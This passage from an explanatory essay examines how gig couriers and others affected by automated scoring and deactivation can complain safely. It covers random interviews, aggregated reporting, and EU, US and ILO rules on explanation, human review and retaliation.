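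The overseer can take on most of the effort by interviewing people at random. A courier who answers the phone hasn't chosen to complain, and her manager can't infer anything from her being called. An outside body should do the interviewing and keep the names, as the university institute did in the garment factories. An open question such as "What went wrong this week?" also lets the courier mention the bridge.

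Suppose interviewers speak to 500 randomly chosen couriers and find that the system wronged 50 of them, or 10%, as in the earlier audit. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) ≈ 0.026

The true rate is therefore probably between 7.4% and 12.6%, if the couriers answer honestly and those who take part resemble those who don't.

If the couriers would not answer honestly without protection, the interviewers could add hard garbling at 20%. When chance alone decides how many answers the software changes, the range widens to 5.1%–14.9%. When the software changes exactly 100 of the 500 answers, the range widens only to 7.1%–12.9%, because the loss of precision is the same as interviewing 400 people instead of 500. This is why the researchers in Bangladesh accepted the weaker protection of fixed numbers.

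People who don't take part can shift the result by more than the margin of error. The Bangladeshi survey interviewed 63% of the workers it tried to recruit and missed the rest mostly because their phone numbers were out of date. At that rate, a company would have to pick about 794 couriers to get 500 interviews. If the system had wronged 20% of the 294 who weren't interviewed, the true rate among all 794 would be 13.7%, outside the range the interviews gave. Couriers who have lost their accounts are especially likely to be missing, so the list should include people who left recently.

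Results are less precise for small groups. If the 500 interviews are spread evenly over ten cities, each city has 50, and a measured rate of 10% in one city could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 18%. Publishing results for a small city also makes it easier to guess who said what. The interviews don't fix anything for the 50 couriers who described a problem unless the interviewer offers to pass their cases on and they agree to give up their anonymity.

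### Making complaints lead to something

A safe channel won't help if people think nobody reads what they send. The courier who expected a 10% chance of a correction would write, despite her fears, if she thought the chance was above 12.5%. A company could raise her estimate by publishing what people reported and how it responded, for example that 14 couriers reported a closed bridge and staff corrected the map two days later.

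In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed aggregated individual reporting, a channel for AI systems that ties reports to action from the start. Anyone affected by a particular system can describe a bad experience with it. An administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns in them lead to a response. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity.

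Their proposal is modelled on the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, because some people would have fallen ill anyway, so officials look for side effects that people report more often than usual after a particular vaccine. Analysis of such reports helped to show that the heart inflammation linked to Covid-19 vaccines mainly affected younger men. In a hospital, the same approach could reveal that an AI program for writing up appointments tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell the program's maker.

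Different groups may report at different rates, so the administrator has to assume a limit on how large that difference can be. If women make up 20% of a platform's couriers but send 40% of the reports about wrongful deactivation, they report 2.7 times as often per person as men. If the administrator is confident that wrongly deactivated women are at most 1.5 times as likely to report it as wrongly deactivated men, then the platform must be wrongly deactivating women at least about 1.8 times as often as men. If women might be three times as likely to report, the administrator can't conclude from the same figures that the platform wrongly deactivates women more often.

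Fear of a score can also hide a rise in harm from an administrator who investigates when reports exceed their usual level. In the earlier example of the complaint equation, a new score cut the report rate from 20% to 6%, so harm would have to more than triple before the number of reports returned to its old level. Aggregated reporting therefore still needs protection for the people who report, and occasional random interviews to check how many stay silent.

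Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may try to manipulate the system, as crowds do when they leave hostile reviews of a product, or may not bother to report. They know of no AI system with such a channel in mainstream use, so nobody yet knows how serious these problems would be.

A developer that runs the reporting channel can look up its own records and fix the fault, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outsider can publish the reports but can't change the software, and may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that an outsider built to check Uber's payments to its couriers, no longer exists.

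Two earlier projects gathered data from the public, with very different results. FairFare collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, who used the figures to organise, and its findings influenced legislation. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the flagged videos, and that people outside the English-speaking world were worst affected. YouTube responded in public statements but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

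## Legal protection for complaint and appeal

Some governments have made it a legal duty for companies to let couriers complain safely, because a company can break a promise to do so. The most detailed law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps like Glovo's. Two broader EU laws also apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act restricts AI systems according to the risk they pose.

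A rule can protect the person who complains without telling the overseer anything, as the directive's main provisions show.

| What the rule does | Articles | Does it protect the person who complains? | Does it inform the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans certain uses of data | 7 | Yes, by removing some means of punishment | No |
| Requires explanation and human review | 9–11 | Partly, by correcting bad decisions afterwards | Yes |
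| Forbids retaliation | 22–23 | Yes | Only if people trust it enough to speak |
| Guarantees a channel | 12 and 20 | Yes | Article 12 does, but Article 20 does so only if workers' representatives pass complaints on |

### Bans on certain data and scores

Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated systems to:

- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives
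- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or taking collective action
- infer union membership, health, political opinions and other sensitive facts.

These bans apply from recruitment onward and protect self-employed couriers as well as employees. A platform would break several of them if it scanned couriers' messages to rank the couriers by how likely they were to organise a strike.

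Deliveroo's booking system in Bologna would be harder to challenge under Article 7, because it counted missed sessions and made no predictions about strikes. The court relied on discrimination law, which applies to a rule's effect regardless of the data it uses.

The AI Act has banned some social scoring since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A landlord who rejected tenants because software scored them poorly for their online arguments would risk breaking the ban under the first condition. The Florence score used delivery records to assign delivery shifts, so only the second condition could apply, and a court would have to decide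 how many lost shifts are out of proportion to a few late deliveries.

The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. In the EU, this ban would cover software that scored call centre agents on how angry they sounded. It doesn't apply to the British call centres whose staff complained about sentiment scores. The directive's ban on emotional data isn't limited to biometric data, so it also covers mood inferred from typed messages, but it protects only people who work through platforms.

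### When producing a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their own side and contest the result.

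The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. If a credit bureau computes a score and a bank clerk then refuses the loan, the bureau can argue that it didn't make the decision, and the bank can argue that the decision wasn't automated because a human made it.

A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sent it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have no duty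 to tell her.

It is unclear how much a lender must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. A lender that refuses 95% of applicants below a certain score and 5% of those above it would be in a similar position, while one that refuses 60% and 40% could more plausibly argue that its staff make the decisions. An applicant sees only her own refusal, so she would need a regulator or a court to obtain the lender's refusal rates.

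The Court of Justice again considered secrecy in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

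Article 22 also led to one of the largest fines under the GDPR, €824,990,000, which the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, says in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's systems suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them over low customer ratings, without any human involvement. The Next Web reported in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* that Uber will appeal.

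The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a complaint for more than 170 drivers. It took six years, a long time to go without an account. But no driver had to challenge Uber alone, and the authority learned about a fault that affected many more people than had complained.

### Explanation and human review

The Platform Work Directive covers decisions that an automated system supports as well as those it takes, so it applies to many decisions that the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions leaves out. Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers which data its decision systems use, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how a worker's behaviour affects the result. It must do so by the first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever a worker asks.

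A courier who reads that support messages don't count towards her score has less reason to be afraid of writing one.

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and employ enough people to do it. These staff must have the authority to override the software, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. This protection matters because an analyst who finds that the app penalizes couriers for a closed bridge may be as nervous about telling her boss as the couriers are about telling support.

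Article 11 sets out what happens when a worker objects:

1. The platform explains the decision and names a contact person who can discuss it. For a suspension, refused payment or similar decision, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.
2. The worker, or a representative acting for her, asks for a review.
3. The platform sends a specific written answer within two weeks.
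4. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform corrects it or, if that is impossible, pays compensation.
5. The platform takes the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, and changes or abandons the system if appropriate.

The last step is the most useful to an overseer because one person's appeal creates a duty to look for the cause. But it applies only if the decision infringed someone's rights, and a badly planned route that wastes ten minutes may not infringe any.

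The deadlines are also awkward. The platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but two weeks from "the adoption of the decision" to correct it. If a courier objects on the tenth day after a suspension, the reply may arrive on day 24, when the deadline for correction has apparently passed. National laws could fix this by counting the correction period from the review.

Article 11 excludes some self-employed people who sell to consumers through a platform and have separate rights under a 2019 EU regulation. It also works best for people who have already been punished, so a company will learn more from the reviews about wrongful suspensions than about the faults that working couriers notice every day.

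Borrowers, tenants and ordinary employees must rely on the AI Act for similar protection. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that seriously harms them. *EU AI Act Article 86*, from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, notes that this right applies even if a human made the final decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring, and allocating tasks or monitoring performance at work.

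But in July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules. The amended *Article 113* of the AI Act moves the rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include human oversight and an employer's duty to tell workers before using such a system on them. According to the law firm Freshfields, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance would not be ready in time.

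Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them don't apply until the end of 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. Until a court decides this, a rejected borrower is probably better off relying on the SCHUFA ruling.

### Bans on retaliation

Article 22 of the EU Platform Work Directive requires governments to protect platform workers and their representatives from adverse treatment by the platform, and from adverse consequences of complaining to the platform or of legal proceedings to enforce their rights. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring platforms to keep complaints out of workers' scores.

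The article may not cover the courier's report about the bridge. It mentions complaints to the platform, but also "the aim of enforcing compliance" with the directive's rights, and lawyers could disagree about whether every protected complaint must have that aim. If so, the courier is protected when she asks why her score fell but not when she reports a mistake on the map. A government that wanted to encourage useful reports could settle this in its national law by protecting any complaint made in good faith.

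Retaliation is also hard to prove. Article 23 of the EU Platform Work Directive bans platforms from dismissing people, or ending their contracts, for using their rights. If a worker shows facts that suggest this happened, the platform has to prove it had another reason. But this rule covers only dismissal and "equivalent action". Suppose a courier's score falls from 4.2 to 3.6 in the week after she complains, and she loses her Saturday shifts. Article 22 still protects her in principle, but the platform doesn't have to disprove the connection unless a court treats the lost shifts as equivalent to dismissal.

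EU whistleblowing law gives stronger protection to people who report certain breaches of EU law, including breaches of data protection rules. If they are treated badly after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. The law also covers self-employed people. A courier who reported that the app was secretly analysing her mood would therefore have stronger protection than one who reported a closed bridge, although the report about the bridge might be more useful to the company.

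All these rules work mainly after harm has occurred, but the American ban on penalising good-faith credit disputes can work earlier, when lenders build their models.

### Channels the platform may not watch

Article 20 requires platforms to give workers a private and secure channel for contacting each other and their representatives, and forbids platforms from accessing or monitoring it. Couriers have already built such channels on WhatsApp and Telegram, but newcomers have to know someone to get in. A channel inside the app could reach all workers on their first day.

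It protects people well because the company can't read it, but that also means it can't correct the map unless someone passes the message on. Representatives can request reviews on a worker's behalf under Article 11 and join court cases under Article 19. Article 13 gives employees' representatives a right to be consulted before a platform introduces or substantially changes its automated systems. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must also pay for an expert to help them, as long as the cost is proportionate. Most of these provisions go unused where couriers have no representatives.

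Article 12 requires "effective reporting channels" for telling the platform about violence and harassment. That should help a driver whose only options are to tick the wrong reason for a cancellation or say nothing. But Article 12 protects only people with an employment relationship, and many couriers and drivers officially have none. The directive tries to reduce that problem by presuming that someone is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

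Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can also complain to the state, through the national market surveillance authority. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several EU countries had yet to appoint all the authorities they need. This makes it hard to know whom to write to.

### After the December 2026 deadline

EU countries had to put the Platform Work Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. Around ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

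Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the eve of the deadline, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the chamber representing Germany's states had pressed the federal government for a draft that autumn. Unions warned that some countries planned to use the occasion to weaken existing labour law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

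The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not companies. Our imaginary courier in Florence can use Italy's new law. A courier in Berlin generally can't sue a private platform for breaking a directive that Germany hasn't implemented, although German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. She can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly in every EU country.

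The Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in putting a directive into national law. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay with the directive that protects whistleblowers.

### American deactivation laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive, so a courier's protection depends on where she works. Seattle's ordinance on deactivation, which took effect on 1 January 2025, gives unusually strong protection. Covered companies must generally give delivery and other app workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them, share the records behind the decision and let them challenge it before a human. The notice period does not apply to serious misconduct. The ordinance also treats some grounds for deactivation as unreasonable, including an average customer rating on its own and a worker's public or private statements about pay and conditions.

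Seattle's ordinance protects complaints unrelated to a formal appeal. For example, it protects a courier who tells a newspaper that the app sends people over a closed bridge, because she is talking about working conditions. But the ordinance restricts deactivation, and a company could assign her worse orders instead.

Uber and Instacart sued, arguing in part that regulating their deactivation policies restricted their freedom of speech. In 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the ordinance while the case continued. Colorado and Minnesota passed laws in 2024 that let ride-hailing drivers contest deactivations, and Washington State lets its drivers appeal with help from a drivers' organisation.

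California's legislature passed a broader bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in 2025. It would have required human review of discipline and dismissals based mainly on automated systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it would impose notification duties on businesses using even harmless tools. The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, approved in September 2025, cover significant decisions about work, loans and housing, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. In many cases a business must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. The rules apply only where software replaces human decision-making or nearly does, which leaves a loophole much like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR.

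The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they complain or act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected seven men whose employer had sacked them for walking out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore after the furnace broke. The law generally does not protect an employee who complains only on his own behalf. It also excludes independent contractors, which is how most American couriers are officially classified.

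Monitoring can expose joint complaints before they become public. In October 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the 1935 law, proposed in a memo that intrusive monitoring be presumed illegal if it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from acting with colleagues. A successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, before the Board had adopted the proposal. An employee can still bring a case about monitoring that targets organising, but can't rely on that presumption.

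### The 2026 convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and workers set labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States and New Zealand voted against the treaty, and the United Kingdom abstained.

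The convention entitles workers to a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm them. They can also request a review, with "appropriate" human involvement, if they are refused pay, suspended or deactivated. The directive is more specific. It sets a two-week limit and requires a human to make the original decision to suspend someone.

The Convention gives stronger protection in cases of danger. Article 5 lets workers leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious threat to their life or health, "without suffering undue consequences". They must then tell the platform without delay, so the provision both protects workers and informs those overseeing them. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that it rules out penalties imposed by automated systems as well as by managers. On that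 reading, a driver's cancellation rate shouldn't rise when she cancels on a violent passenger. De Stefano, a law professor, advised the workers' side during the negotiations, and a platform's lawyers would no doubt dispute which consequences are "undue".

Drivers would benefit from such a rule. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report that drivers in about a dozen countries told the organisation they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts.

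Employers' representatives had argued for more flexible rules and got some of what they wanted. Bot Populi objects that the convention doesn't require platforms to disclose the aims built into their algorithms or the kinds of data they use. A separate recommendation would have given governments more detailed guidance, but the negotiators ran out of time to finish it. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) notes that the convention binds a country only after it ratifies.

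### What companies object to

Companies have serious objections to these rules, and the most common one concerns fraud. A driver who learns exactly which pattern triggered a suspension can avoid that pattern next time, and so can anyone he tells.

Companies sometimes have to act quickly to keep people safe. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that her driver is drunk, the company should immediately stop him from taking another ride. The directive requires a human to make that decision, so the company needs someone on duty at that hour.

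Human review may cost less than the objection implies. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts a month and a reviewer costs €30 an hour. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 2,500 hours and cost €75,000, or €7.50 per suspension. At one minute each they cost €5,000, but a reviewer who has one minute will mostly approve the software's recommendations. The directive requires reviewers to have competence, training and authority but sets no minimum review time, so it would be useful for regulators to ask how often reviewers overrule the system and how long they take.

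Trade secrecy is the weakest of these objections in the EU, because the Court of Justice has explained how to handle it and a regulator can check a formula without publishing it.

### Do people use these rights?

Critics of individual rights reply that the people who most need them are afraid to use them. A right to review raises q, the chance that complaining helps, and a ban on retaliation should lower s. But neither changes unless the courier has heard of the law and believes it. Pars, the Turkish driver who stopped questioning his fares after a two-day suspension, would be hard to convince.

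Evidence on appeals is scarce. The best figure here comes from a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite. Nearly a third of the workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If the workers remembered correctly, that is an alarming error rate for decisions that cut off someone's income. However, Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger rules, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

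The survey result also isn't a success rate for appeals, because some workers may never have appealed. Suppose a platform deactivates 100 workers and later clears 48. If all 100 appealed, 48% of appeals succeeded. If only 60 appealed, 80% succeeded. If the other 40 had equally good cases, the platform wrongly deactivated 32 of them without finding out. The true number would probably be lower, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

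Regulators could require platforms to publish how many accounts they suspend, how many people ask for a review and how many decisions they reverse. Those figures wouldn't explain why the other users didn't appeal, so a regulator could also review a random sample of suspensions that nobody appealed. If 20 out of 100 were wrong, the platform would know that its appeals process was missing a serious problem, and those 20 people could get their accounts back.
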